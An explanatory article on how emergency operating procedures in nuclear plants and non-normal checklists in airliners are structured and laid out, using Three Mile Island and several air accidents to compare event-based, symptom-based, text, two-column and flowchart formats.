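# Format of emergency operating procedures in nuclear power and aviation

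## What an emergency procedure is and how crews use it

An emergency operating procedure (EOP) is a set of written instructions that a nuclear reactor's crew follows after an accident or a serious disturbance. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*, EOPs are meant to help operators limit the consequences of a broad range of accidents and multiple equipment failures. The counterpart for airline pilots is the non-normal checklist, which sets out actions, decisions and notes for a fault or emergency in flight. An airliner carries hundreds of these checklists in its quick reference handbook (QRH), on paper or a tablet.

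Since the late 1970s, both industries have studied how the format of emergency procedures affects crew errors. Format covers whether a procedure is organised around a named event or around symptoms, whether it is laid out as text, columns or a flowchart, and whether it appears on paper or on a screen that keeps track of progress. Content covers the actions themselves, such as which valve to open and when. Although format and content are separate in principle, a layout with little room on the page forces the designer to cut technical detail.

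### Who writes and approves them

In the United States, EOPs start as generic guidelines, which reactor manufacturers write together with owners' groups (associations of the utilities that run one manufacturer's design). Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance* dates the first revision of that company's emergency response guidelines to 1983 and the second to 2005. For boiling-water reactors, a committee of utility experts in operations, engineering and severe accidents writes the guidelines with help from contractors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each plant then turns the generic text into its own procedures, filling in its equipment and its setpoints, the values of pressure, temperature or level at which the crew must act.

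The NRC regulates how plants develop their EOPs more closely than how they word them. It published guidelines for writing EOPs in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Plants responded with what the NRC calls a procedures generation package. *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989) describes the package as four documents: a style guide for the writers, a method for converting the generic guidelines, a programme for testing the result and a programme for training operators in it. The NRC reviews an applicant's plan for developing procedures but does not expect the application to include the detailed procedures. Its inspectors looked at finished EOPs in a later programme.

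Aircraft manufacturers and their subcontractors write the first version of a non-normal checklist, and airlines then change it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airline's cockpit checklists, but approved checklists still vary a good deal. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, compared 11 sets of checklists from North American airlines, covering five aircraft types, and found between 162 and 383 checklists in a set. Three of the sets were for the Airbus A320, which shows checklists on a cockpit display. One airline had its pilots use the displayed versions throughout. The other two each replaced about ten displayed checklists that they considered undesirable, but only four of those were the same at both airlines.

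### Who does what

According to the NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a US control-room crew includes a shift manager, a unit supervisor, unit operators at the controls, a shift technical advisor and non-licensed operators. In an emergency, one person reads the procedure and the others act. At Beznau, a Swiss plant, the shift supervisor works through the paper procedure while operators at the control boards obtain the readings it requires, Modern Power Systems reports. An unofficial online guide, samsinn-wikis' *Control-room Conduct of Operations*, says that in US control rooms a senior operator reads the steps aloud and authorises any move to another procedure. A reactor operator works the controls and calls out the values so that the reader and the technical advisor can cross-check them. The technical advisor also monitors the critical safety functions, the conditions that must hold whatever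 has failed, such as cooling of the reactor core.

An airliner has only two pilots, so nobody is free to do that last job. The pilot flying controls the aircraft and its path, while the pilot monitoring reads the checklist and carries out most of it. Some actions require both pilots to confirm that they have the correct lever, handle or switch before anyone moves it. Burian found this requirement in 24 of the 190 memorised actions that were written as a control and its required position.

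### What a procedure contains

In routine flight, pilots use a normal checklist before take-off or landing to verify that the aircraft is set up properly, and its items may be unrelated. A non-normal checklist is a procedure, a sequence of actions and decisions with an objective, and pilots usually read each line and then do it. The FAA separates "abnormal" situations, which need a response but are seldom urgent, from "emergencies", which threaten the aircraft or the people in it. Boeing and some airlines use "non-normal" for both. Nuclear plants also classify their procedures, commonly as normal, abnormal or emergency, as Barnes and Radford (1987) noted.

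The basic unit of a procedure is the step, a single instruction to do or verify something. A decision is a step whose action depends on a condition. The NRC's convention for text procedures puts the condition first, as in "IF the reactor trips, THEN trip the turbine" (to trip a machine is to shut it down at once). Decisions get harder to read as writers join more conditions with AND and OR. A caution is a warning attached to a step, for instance that the action is irreversible or that further troubleshooting could make a flight-control fault worse. An override step applies throughout part of a procedure. If its condition is met, the crew stops what it is doing and performs that step instead.

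At a branch, the crew moves to another procedure or to another part of the same one. Burian found a few checklists in which pilots had to turn to a second checklist that immediately directed them to a third.

Memory items are the actions that pilots must perform before they have time to open any book. Airlines choose how many to include, and the number varies widely. Burian counted between 1 and 87 in a set. About 12 per cent were conditions, timings or notes rather than actions, so recalling them involved judgement as well as a memorised sequence. Reactor operators have immediate action steps. The first four steps carry that label in *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (2024), a sample by the procedure-software company Volian of the guideline that crews enter when a reactor shuts down.

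### The formats

The oldest format is plain text. Continuous prose works poorly for instructions, and Barnes and colleagues cite 1975 work by Kammann in which readers understood complex prose instructions only two-thirds of the time. Text procedures are therefore written as numbered steps with indented substeps. Most paper checklists in aviation also use a list format, sometimes with lines down the margin connecting a decision to the actions that depend on it.

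Two-column procedures split each step into what should happen and what to do if it does not. In Volian's sample, the left column is headed "Action/Expected Response" and the right column "Response Not Obtained". In one line on the left, the crew checks that the turbine's stop valves have closed. If they have, the crew continues down the left column. If any valve is still open, the crew follows the instruction in the right column to trip the turbine by hand, then returns to the left.

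An algorithmic flowchart breaks a procedure into yes-or-no decisions joined by lines. Questions usually appear in diamonds and actions in rectangles, and the operator follows one line out of each diamond. In a logic tree, which is a type of flowchart, the paths divide and never rejoin, so it stays compact only for short diagnostic tasks. Westinghouse plants use logic trees to keep checking the critical safety functions during an emergency.

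Big-picture flowcharts look similar but have a different purpose. Crews at General Electric's boiling-water reactors need to use several procedures at once, including one for the water level in the reactor vessel. A big-picture flowchart lays these procedures out side by side on a large sheet so that the crew can move between them, and it combines several conditions in one symbol to save space. Barnes and colleagues found that a crew might have to monitor as many as eight paths, spread over more than one sheet.

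In nuclear plants, an on-screen procedure is called a computer-based procedure, and it may or may not include live plant data and built-in controls. The Westinghouse system at Beznau could show the procedure, alarms and plant graphics at the same time on paired displays. Aircraft use the electronic checklist (ECL), a flight-deck display that presents checklists and tracks their completion. Some ECLs are only a page on a tablet, and the pilot ticks each line. Others connect to the aircraft's sensors and mark a sensed item complete when the aircraft detects that the switch or system is in the required state. A finished line turns green on the Boeing 777 and disappears from the display on an Airbus A320. The pilot still has to check off lines that no sensor can check.

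Any of these layouts can hold an event-based or a symptom-based procedure. An event-based procedure deals with one named fault, such as a broken coolant pipe, so the crew has to identify the fault before it can pick the right document. A symptom-based procedure starts from measured conditions, whatever caused them, and the crew continues to respond to those conditions. In Volian's sample, a lit reactor-trip alarm is enough to enter the guideline. Westinghouse states that guidance today must be symptom-based. Aviation is more mixed. For an aircraft that yaws or rolls without a command from the pilots, only two of the 11 sets that Burian examined offered a checklist under that title. With several of the others, the pilots would have needed to work out the cause first.

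### How crews go wrong

Researchers commonly count omission errors, in which someone leaves out a required action, and commission errors, in which someone takes a wrong one. When judging formats, it helps to identify more specifically where the mistake arises. Aviation has many well-documented examples.

The crew may choose the wrong procedure or fail to find the right one. A stopped engine can trigger a low-oil-pressure alert, and Burian reports in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* that crews in simulator training have often worked through the oil-pressure checklist when they needed the one for a lost engine. In 1980 the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 searched the "Abnormal" part of the handbook for several minutes for a cargo-fire checklist that was under "Emergency". All 301 people aboard died, though the misplaced checklist was only one of several failings.

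Crews that lose their place in a procedure often also skip steps. One pilot complained to the US incident-reporting system that an airline's new handbook printed vital steps and minor notes in the same type, causing crews to get lost and miss steps. In the reactor industry, placekeeping means any way of keeping track of which steps are done and which one is current. Operators of boiling-water reactors had severe placekeeping trouble with text procedures in notebooks because they had to follow several pages at once. Skipped steps can also matter late in an emergency. In 1996 the flight engineer of FedEx flight 1406 left out two steps of a fire checklist, and the crew's escape after landing was slower because the cabin was still pressurized.

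Pilots follow the wrong branch of a procedure partly because of how the page is spaced. Burian noticed that a reader's eye could skip a condition near the top of a continuation page and land on the indented actions below it, which apply only if the condition is true. An advantage of paper is that the actions for the other answer remain on the page if the pilot later realises the mistake.

A crew can also have the right procedure open but act on a mistaken belief about the plant's state. For example, a step may tell operators to start a coolant pump only if pumps are available and the water is far enough below its boiling point. An operator who checks the pumps and then the water may, under stress, misremember the first result when combining the two. Barnes and colleagues use this example to explain why a chart with one question per symbol might help.

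Finally, the procedure may not fit the emergency. In March 2000 the captain of a Boeing 737 saw airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed with the first officer's, then lost them altogether, and could find no checklist for the situation. The aircraft returned safely in good weather, and mechanics found a damaged external vane that fed the captain's displays. Other checklists fit the fault but take too long to complete. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists used aboard Swissair flight 111 in 1998 could have taken 30 minutes or more, but the aircraft hit the sea about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an odd smell.

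In these cases, whether the error lies in carrying out the procedure or in the procedure itself matters more than the type of mistake. Skipping a line, or opening a valve that the checklist requires to be closed, is an error in carrying out a sound procedure. A missing checklist, a wrong instruction or a sequence too long for the time left is an error in the procedure itself, and perfect compliance does not correct it. Burian found fuel-leak checklists that put the instruction to divert to the nearest suitable airport in the middle or close to the end. A better typeface would help a crew reach that instruction sooner but would not correct its position in the checklist.

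Only people who understand the situation can catch errors of that kind during the emergency. Crews in a simulator study for the NRC did so, using their own assessment of events to handle what the procedures had not fully addressed. *Understanding Procedure Development in Nuclear Domain with Practice Theory*, a study of a Finnish plant, treats procedures as resources that need skilled users and cannot guarantee safety by themselves. Barnes and colleagues warn that an operator who does not know the reason for a step cannot question it, and that dividing a procedure into very simple steps tends to hide the reasons. A format that reduces errors in carrying out a procedure can therefore also make a faulty procedure harder to catch. People who approve an AI system's plan are in much the same position, because they must notice when the plan is wrong, and a layout that makes it easy to follow may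 not help them do that.

In 1989 so few experiments existed on flowchart procedures that Barnes and colleagues presented their own design advice as hypotheses to be tested. The evidence on format in general is uneven and comes from several kinds of study. Accident investigations show how a format failed once, but not how often it fails. Design analysis predicts errors from the structure of the page. Experiments can isolate the effect of layout, but usually with simplified tasks. Simulator studies put real crews under realistic workloads, but in small numbers. Observers of procedures in service see ordinary work and very few emergencies.

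## Accident investigations: procedures organised by event or by symptom

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling water rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water from boiling. The reactor then shut down. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

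President Carter's commission on the accident found that the indicator light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications, so the reactor lost coolant for over two hours. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says that some 32,000 gallons, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. It also says that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the crew had closed a backup valve or left the emergency injection pumps running.

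### What the crew saw and which procedures they had

Two of the main gauges seemed to conflict, because the pressure was falling, as it does in a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, and as the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil and pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The crew thought the high level meant the system had too much water, so they cut back the injection.

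Eytchison (1979), in *Technical Assessment of Operating, Abnormal, and Emergency Procedures*, reviewed the plant's procedures for the Commission's staff. Of the 15 procedures relevant to the accident, out of 70, Eytchison judged seven adequate, four usable but significantly deficient, and four inadequate. None of the four emergency procedures among the 15 was judged adequate.

The most important procedure covered loss of coolant, with separate sections for small and large leaks. For a small leak, the symptoms included a pressurizer level that fell and then steadied. For a large one, the level fell rapidly and kept falling. Neither list included a rising level, and nothing in the procedure indicated that a leak could be under way without all the symptoms. A crew that saw the level rising and checked it against the lists therefore had a reason to rule out the correct procedure.

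The instructions for a stuck-open relief valve were in a different document, on pressurizer failures. One listed symptom was that the pressure had dropped below 2,205 pounds per square inch and the valve had failed to close, which operators could not recognise without knowing the valve's position. Another was a hot discharge pipe, but this was weak evidence of a new fault because a valve had already been leaking that morning. Eytchison thought these instructions belonged in the loss-of-coolant procedure because the plant lost its coolant through a stuck valve.

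The procedures that did match what the crew believed was happening were little help. The turbine-trip procedure listed the opening of the relief valve as an expected event but had no step for checking that it closed. It also required operators to hold the pressurizer level at 240 inches, drawing water off if necessary. The reactor-trip procedure had no step for finding out why the reactor had tripped. A separate operating procedure limited the pressurizer level to 385 inches, with no exception for emergencies.

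Some of these flaws came from the event-based structure. The crew had to identify the event before they could choose a document, the symptom lists for each event were incomplete, and the instructions for one leak were in two places. Others were bad instructions, which a correct diagnosis would not have fixed. The section on small leaks required operators who had started injection by hand to throttle it to hold the level at 220 inches. The section on large leaks required them to override the automatic signal and throttle the pumps to prevent pump damage, however severe the leak. Eytchison concluded that the procedure might not keep the core intact even in the accident it was written for.

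Its wording could also have left a crew that had found the right pages unsure how to proceed. At one point, operators were to continue an orderly shutdown if they could keep the level above its low alarm and the pressure above the injection setpoint. If they could not keep "the level above the alarm and the pressure above the setpoint", they were to treat the leak as a major rupture. A crew with a high level and a low pressure clearly failed the condition for an orderly shutdown, but whether they met the condition for a major rupture depended on how they read the "and".

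The industry had already had a warning on 24 September 1977, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, built by the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island, lost its feedwater and had a relief valve stick open. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did. Eytchison found no evidence that the Three Mile Island procedures drew on experience at other plants of that make.

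### The regulator's response

NRC's *Task I.C* records the work on procedures under the action plan that the agency published in May 1980, after the accident. The NRC clarified the plan's requirements in November, and all four US reactor manufacturers then reanalysed accidents and transients and submitted new technical guidelines. The NRC issued draft criteria for writing EOPs in June 1981 and the final version, NUREG-0899, in September 1982. NUREG-0899 called for procedures that would let a crew keep the plant safe without first working out which accident had happened.

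The agency also had to rank this work against other reforms, so its contractor had to estimate the benefit. The contractor assumed that a long-term programme to upgrade procedures of all kinds would cut errors by operations staff by 30 per cent. This lowered the estimated frequency of core melt at a pressurised-water reactor from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation. NRC staff then assumed that better EOPs would account for about three-quarters of the gain. For the narrower task of checking the manufacturers' accident analyses, the assumed cut in operator error was 7 per cent. None of these figures came from watching crews use old and new procedures.

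### How a symptom-based set works

The Westinghouse Owners Group's *Emergency Response Guidelines* (1982) show the new structure in detail. The crew starts with one guideline, E-0, whenever the reactor trips or the safety injection system starts pumping water into the reactor's cooling system. The 1982 version of E-0 has 47 steps, which the crew works through roughly as follows.

1. In steps 1 to 20, the crew confirms that the automatic systems have worked: the reactor and turbine have tripped, the emergency power is on, the valves are in the right positions and the pumps are running. If the reactor has not tripped or the emergency power has failed, the crew leaves at once for a contingency guideline.
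2. In steps 21 to 29, the crew looks for any sign of a real accident, such as low coolant pressure or high radiation in the containment building. One abnormal reading takes the crew straight to step 30. Only if everything looks normal do they consider whether the injection started by mistake and can stop.
3. In steps 30 and 31, the crew checks that the pressurizer's spray and relief valves are shut, closes them if they are not, and decides whether to stop the main coolant pumps.
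4. In steps 32 to 34, the crew diagnoses. A low pressure in one steam generator means a leak on the steam side and takes them to guideline E-2. High radiation or a high water level in the containment sump takes them to E-1, for loss of reactor coolant. Radiation in the steam system means a broken steam generator tube and takes them to E-3.
5. If none of those applies, the crew starts monitoring the critical safety functions at step 35, stabilises the plant, and at step 47 goes back to step 21 to diagnose again.

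At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level alone could justify cutting back injection. Under step 28, operators can stop injection if the coolant pressure is above a set value and not falling, the pressurizer level is high enough, the water is safely below its boiling point, and the steam generators can remove heat. If any condition fails, they must leave it on.

Westinghouse's logic trees for the critical safety functions are called status trees. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) describes the version at a Westinghouse plant in Alabama. Its six functions protect three physical barriers to radiation: the fuel and its metal cladding, the coolant system boundary, and the containment building. The functions are ranked in the order of the barriers, except that coolant inventory comes last because the core-cooling tree already covers any dangerous shortage of water.

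| Priority | Critical safety function | Main readings on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality (the nuclear reaction stays shut down) | Reactor power and its rate of change |
| 2 | Core cooling | Coolant pressure, temperature at the core exit |
| 3 | Heat sink (somewhere for the heat to go) | Steam generator level and pressure, emergency feedwater flow |
| 4 | Integrity of the coolant system | Coolant pressure and temperature |
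| 5 | Containment | Pressure, radiation and sump level in the building |
| 6 | Coolant inventory | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the reactor vessel |

Every path through a tree ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it is not satisfied and the crew may act, orange means it is under severe challenge and the crew must act promptly, and red means it is in jeopardy and the crew must act immediately. The name of a function restoration procedure appears next to every yellow, orange or red end.

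The crew deals with all reds first, in the order of the trees, then all oranges, then all yellows. A red on containment therefore comes after a red on core cooling but before any orange. Pressurizer level, the reading that dominated the crew's thinking at Three Mile Island, is in the lowest-priority tree, along with a temperature that can help reveal steam in the reactor vessel.

A restoration procedure overrides the recovery procedure the crew has been following. The crew only has to decide that a function is failing, not that its diagnosis was wrong. The trees are limited because they can show all six functions as satisfied even after a large pipe break has permanently destroyed the coolant boundary. The aim then is to protect the two remaining barriers.

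### One leak through both structures

Suppose the Three Mile Island leak happens at a plant with event-based procedures and the crew identifies it correctly. They turn to the section on a stuck-open relief valve and stop the leak by closing the isolation valve behind it. The section's only other immediate action is to make sure the pressurizer's heaters are on, so no symptom-based procedure could be much quicker.

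Suppose the crew believes the indicator light and treats the event as an ordinary turbine trip. The level rises, and they draw water off as the procedure directs. Injection starts automatically when the pressure falls low enough, and they throttle it because the level is high. Nothing in the procedure they are following directs them to the loss-of-coolant procedure. They will switch to it only if someone doubts the first diagnosis, which the high level seems to confirm.

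Under the Westinghouse guideline, the same crew would enter E-0 because the reactor had tripped. At step 21 they would find the coolant pressure low and go to step 30, bypassing the steps in which they could have stopped the injection. At step 30 they would check whether the relief valves were closed. With an accurate indicator, they would see that one was open and close it or its backup, without having identified the accident. With Three Mile Island's misleading light, they would take the valve to be closed and move on, and the leak would continue.

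The diagnosis could also go wrong. If the pressure in one steam generator were 100 pounds per square inch below the others for some unrelated reason, step 32 of the guideline would wrongly send the crew to E-2, the procedure for a leak on the steam side, before they had looked at the containment. But the injection would still be running, and somebody would still be working through the status trees. If the water in the core started to boil, the core-cooling tree would no longer be green. If it went to orange or red, the crew would break off E-2 and restore cooling without knowing about the valve.

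If the steam pressures matched, the crew would check the containment at step 33. A relief valve discharges into a tank first, so the containment readings might still be normal. At step 38 they would check that tank and look for the cause of any abnormal reading. At step 41 they would return to step 31 because the coolant pressure is low, and on the next pass the containment readings may have risen enough to take them to E-1.

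The advantage of symptom-based procedures in this example is that a wrong diagnosis does less damage and does not last as long. However, the example compares the procedures only on paper, and Three Mile Island was not a Westinghouse plant. Part of the benefit also comes from stricter conditions for stopping injection, which an event-based procedure could have included too.

### What event-based procedures do better

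*Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the main argument for event-based procedures, which is that the writer can specify the most suitable actions for each event. By contrast, the response to a threatened safety function need not be the best one, as long as it protects the function until the crew has diagnosed the event.

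When a steam generator tube breaks, for example, coolant escapes into that steam generator, and radioactive steam can then reach the atmosphere. Pumping in more water keeps the core covered, but it also keeps the pressure up and pushes more coolant through the break. The specific remedy is to isolate the damaged steam generator, lower the reactor's pressure to match the steam generator's, and then cut back the injection. A crew that responded to low pressure only by adding water would protect the core but prolong the release.

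Event-specific procedures become more numerous as they cover more events, and combinations of failures multiply them. One possible response to Three Mile Island was to write more cases. Eytchison attached part of a loss-of-coolant procedure from the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which had eight cases, six of them small breaks, separated mainly by whether feedwater and the main coolant pumps were available. The symptoms listed for one of these cases included the pattern missing from the Three Mile Island procedure, a pressurizer level that falls at first and may increase later. A crew with that page open would have recognised the leak more easily, but they would have had to choose among eight cases to find the page.

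For this reason the IAEA recommended using both structures together, with the safety-function procedures taking priority. In one country it described, operators follow event-based procedures while a shift technical advisor watches the overall state of the plant and can order them to switch. It also warned that the two sets of procedures may contradict each other and that the writers have to resolve any contradictions in advance. The Westinghouse design combines both structures as well, since crews use symptoms to reach the event-specific guidelines E-1, E-2 and E-3. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two tracks at Point Lepreau in Canada, one for upsets whose cause the crew recognises and another for when the critical safety parameters are out of bounds. Crews at General Electric's boiling-water plants instead run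 several symptom-based procedures at once.

Organising procedures by symptom does not entirely remove the problem of diagnosis. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report by the consultants Wood-Leaver and Associates, accepted that the new approaches could work in theory, but warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so a crew watching only a few safety functions might still diagnose ambiguously and respond badly. To find such cases, the consultants proposed mapping the operators' actions through each likely accident sequence. When they applied the method to the Westinghouse guidelines in a second volume of the report, Westinghouse had not yet finished the restoration guidelines, which were meant to catch a wrong diagnosis.

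### Airliners: one cause, many alerts

For most non-normal checklists, the aircraft detects a condition and displays an alert message, and the pilots find the checklist whose title matches it. Burian describes an exact match between title and message as the prevailing industry standard, which lets pilots confirm that they have the right checklist. Some ECLs bring up the matching checklist automatically. This works well when an alert corresponds to one fault, because the alert in effect identifies the fault.

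Organising procedures by alert works badly when one fault disturbs several systems. An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot tubes, which point forward into the airflow. The instruments, autopilot and warning systems all use this measurement, so a blocked tube can set off alerts in each of them.

On 6 February 1996, a Boeing 757 flying as Birgenair flight 301 took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic with a blocked airspeed-sensing tube on the captain's side. The captain's airspeed reading was wrong from the take-off run and became far too high during the climb. The crew received advisory messages about the rudder ratio and the Mach/speed trim, neither of which mentioned airspeed. An overspeed warning sounded, and then the control column began to shake, warning of a stall, in which an aircraft flies too slowly for its wings to hold it up. The autopilot, relying on the false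 reading, had raised the nose and slowed the aircraft. All 189 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board later recommended that the flight manual tell pilots that the two advisories together indicate an airspeed discrepancy, which would make the combination a symptom that crews could recognise.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes. The measured speeds were inconsistent for less than a minute. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The displays showed these disconnections and a change in the flight-control mode, but no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the crew never called for it. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing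 all 228 people on board.

The checklist that both crews needed resembles a symptom-based procedure in content. Pilots set a known nose angle and engine thrust that will keep the aircraft flying whatever the speed display shows, then look for the faulty instrument. But they have to realise that the instruments are wrong before they can start the checklist, and the alerts indicate other problems. At a nuclear plant, somebody checks the status trees whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but neither crew had an equivalent check to bring them to the airspeed checklist. In both accidents, the pilots also did not recover from a stall, which is a matter of training and flying skill, so a better route to the checklist might not have saved them.

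### Swissair 111 and the smoke template

Smoke is harder still, because an aircraft's sensors may not detect it and the pilots may not be able to tell where it comes from. Older handbooks often had separate checklists for different sources of smoke, such as air conditioning and electrical equipment, so pilots had to identify the source before they could choose one. The crew of Swissair flight 111 initially thought an odd smell in the cockpit was smoke from the air conditioning. The smell came from a fire above the ceiling, and all 229 people on board died when the aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998.

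According to AeroSafety World's *Checking the Checklists* (2016), this accident, more than almost any before it, made the industry reconsider what guidance to give crews for smoke, fire and fumes that trigger no alert. The result was a common template for manufacturers and airlines, which replaces the separate checklists with a single one that the crew can start when they smell or see smoke. It has a reminder near the top that they may need to divert. The crew then takes a few quick steps against the most probable sources, before identifying the real one, and starts a diversion unless they can see the source and put it out quickly. If smoke becomes the greatest threat at any point, they leave the sequence to clear it. Much like the nuclear guidelines, the template is entered by symptom, puts early protective action before diagnosis, and includes a condition that overrides the sequence.

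Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that the fire spread too fast for Swissair 111 to have landed safely in Halifax even if the crew had headed straight there when they first reported smoke. So although the checklists were too long for the time available, a better one would not have changed the outcome.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators can show that a particular page could not have worked, as Eytchison did with the list of symptoms for a leak. But they seldom fully examine the crews that coped with the same page, and they have no comparable crew that faced the same failure with a different procedure.

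The operators at Davis-Besse are the nearest example of such a crew. They found the open valve and closed off the leak after about twenty minutes, and the core was not damaged. But the reactor had been running at about 9 per cent of full power, so it had much less heat to remove than the one at Three Mile Island, and the crews and control rooms were different. Derivan's title suggests another explanation for the 1979 accident, that the operators acted as they had been trained to. If so, rewriting the procedures without changing the training might have achieved little.

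The turbine-trip procedure could have taught operators to fear a high pressurizer level, but Eytchison too wrote that whether it did "cannot be determined". An NRC inquiry group treated control-room design, training and emergency procedures together as possible causes of the operators' errors.

The reforms also overlapped. In December 1982 the NRC (1982) sent licensees one set of requirements covering new safety displays, control-room design reviews, better instruments for accident conditions, emergency response facilities and upgraded EOPs. Operator training was changing in the same years. If crews made fewer errors afterwards, the cause could have been a display that showed the state of the core, more simulator practice or a better procedure, and it is impossible to tell which from the accident record.

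## Design analysis: text, columns and flowcharts

When US nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures in the 1980s, many drew the new ones as flowcharts. NRC staff reviewing the plans found that the agency's 1982 guidelines were little help in judging flowcharts because they were so unlike text. The NRC commissioned a study from Battelle, a research organisation, in which Barnes and colleagues worked out which errors each layout ought to prevent and which it might cause.

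The team searched the literature of computing, accounting, map-making, graphic design, technical writing and psychology. Most writing on flowcharts concerned computer code, and the team found only a few studies of people following a flowchart as a procedure. They collected charts from seven plant operators, covering both pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, and interviewed three firms that produced charts for plants, including General Electric. They also met three examiners who test reactor operators for their licences and had seen crews use flowcharts in those tests. Five Battelle scientists, only one of whom had experience with EOPs, looked over four of the charts as newcomers. The team did not watch crews or count errors, so it could identify errors that a layout permits, but not how often trained crews make them.

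### One decision in three layouts

The report's main example is a step from a pressurised-water reactor. Reactor coolant pumps push water round the loops that connect the reactor to its steam generators. A crew that has stopped the pumps in an accident may want to restart them, but only when the water is far enough below its boiling point, a margin called subcooling. As text, the step is one sentence:

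> IF reactor coolant pumps are available AND subcooling is adequate, THEN start one pump in each loop.

The operator has to remember the first result while checking the second, which Barnes and colleagues admit is a small demand except under stress. If either condition is false, the operator also has to skip the rest of the sentence and find the next step.

In the two-column format that many plants use, the same step could look like this (the wording is an illustration, not a plant's own):

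| Step | Expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check reactor coolant pumps: available | Go to step 4 |
| 2 | Check subcooling: adequate | Go to step 4. WHEN subcooling is adequate, THEN do step 3 |
| 3 | Start one pump in each loop | |
| 4 | Continue with the recovery | |

Jung (2016), in *User Interface and Interaction for Procedure Execution to Reduce Human Error*, compares the two-column format to exception handling in programming, where the normal case goes in one block and the response to failures in another. Jung thinks the two columns are much easier for a person to follow than exception-handling code.

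An algorithmic flowchart gives each condition its own question:

```
Is subcooling adequate?  ---- No ----+
          |                          |
         Yes                         |
          v                          |
Are coolant pumps available?  - No --+
          |                          |
         Yes                         |
          v                          |
Start one pump in each loop          |
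          |                          |
          v                          |
      Next step  <-------------------+
```

In the flowchart, the operator has nothing to remember. Anyone who reaches the question about the pumps must already have found that subcooling was adequate, because a "no" would have led past it. The operator also has nothing to skip, since they follow a single line out of each question.

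The advantage of a flowchart should grow with the number of conditions, and most of all where a step mixes AND with OR. In the instruction "IF A AND B, OR C, THEN do D", the three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and D is the right action in five of them. A reader who attaches the OR to B, so that A is always required, will do D in only three, and will wrongly omit it in the two cases where C is true and A is false. Eytchison found this kind of ambiguity in the Three Mile Island procedure for loss of coolant. A chart of single questions removes it.

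A decision table removes it too. It gives each combination of conditions its own column, with the right action underneath, but the number of columns doubles with each added condition. The reader must also settle every condition before taking any action. Barnes and colleagues borrow an example from Fitter and Green in which a diner has to decide before the meal whether to order coffee afterwards, without knowing whether the food will be salty. In a reactor, one action often changes the next reading, so a table suits only decisions the crew can make all at once.

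To support the case for flowcharts, the report cites studies from other fields. Kammann found that people understood telephone dialling instructions better from a flowchart than from prose. In a study by Aspinall, nurses' diagnoses were more accurate with decision trees than with the usual method of recalling a memorised list of symptoms. Neither prose nor recall is a fair stand-in for the numbered IF-THEN steps or two columns that reactor crews would otherwise use. Kammann also compared a flowchart that had only yes-or-no questions, and could require seven decisions, with one that allowed several answers to a question and required no more than three. Readers made about as many errors with either but were faster with the second, so splitting a decision into the smallest possible steps does not always help.

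### When a condition changes after the crew has passed it

Suppose subcooling is inadequate when the crew reaches the first question in the chart. They follow the "no" line, which skips the question about the pumps and the instruction to start one, and carry on with the recovery. Later the water cools and subcooling becomes adequate. Pumps are available, so both conditions for starting one are now met, but no line leads back from the crew's new place in the chart, and if they follow it exactly they never start a pump.

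Barnes and colleagues attribute the problem to the arrows, which strongly suggest that one thing comes before another. The plant may meet the conditions in a different order from the one the designer drew. In the text version, AND joins the two conditions without implying a sequence, so the operator can check either one first.

This comparison is a little generous to text. A crew that reads the sentence once, finds subcooling inadequate and moves on will miss the recovery in the same way. What would catch it is a standing instruction, like the one beginning with WHEN in the right-hand column of the table above, and a writer has to remember to include one in any format. In text that costs a few words. In an algorithmic chart every remedy has a drawback:

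- The designer can draw a line from the "no" back to the same question, but Barnes and colleagues advise against such loops. Operators do not go round them. They stop and wait.
- An octagon, shaped like a stop sign, with the words "wait until" makes the waiting explicit, but it also holds up every step below it.
- Repeating the question further down works if the designer guesses correctly where the crew will be when the condition changes, and it makes the chart longer.
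- A bracket down the side can mark all the steps during which an instruction stays in force. It is hard to draw when the path winds through several columns.

Steps that depend on time raise the same problem. A crew may have to close a valve thirty minutes after opening it, or repeat a check every fifteen minutes, and neither step fits naturally on a line that runs in one direction. The report suggests leaving a space for the operator to write down the start time.

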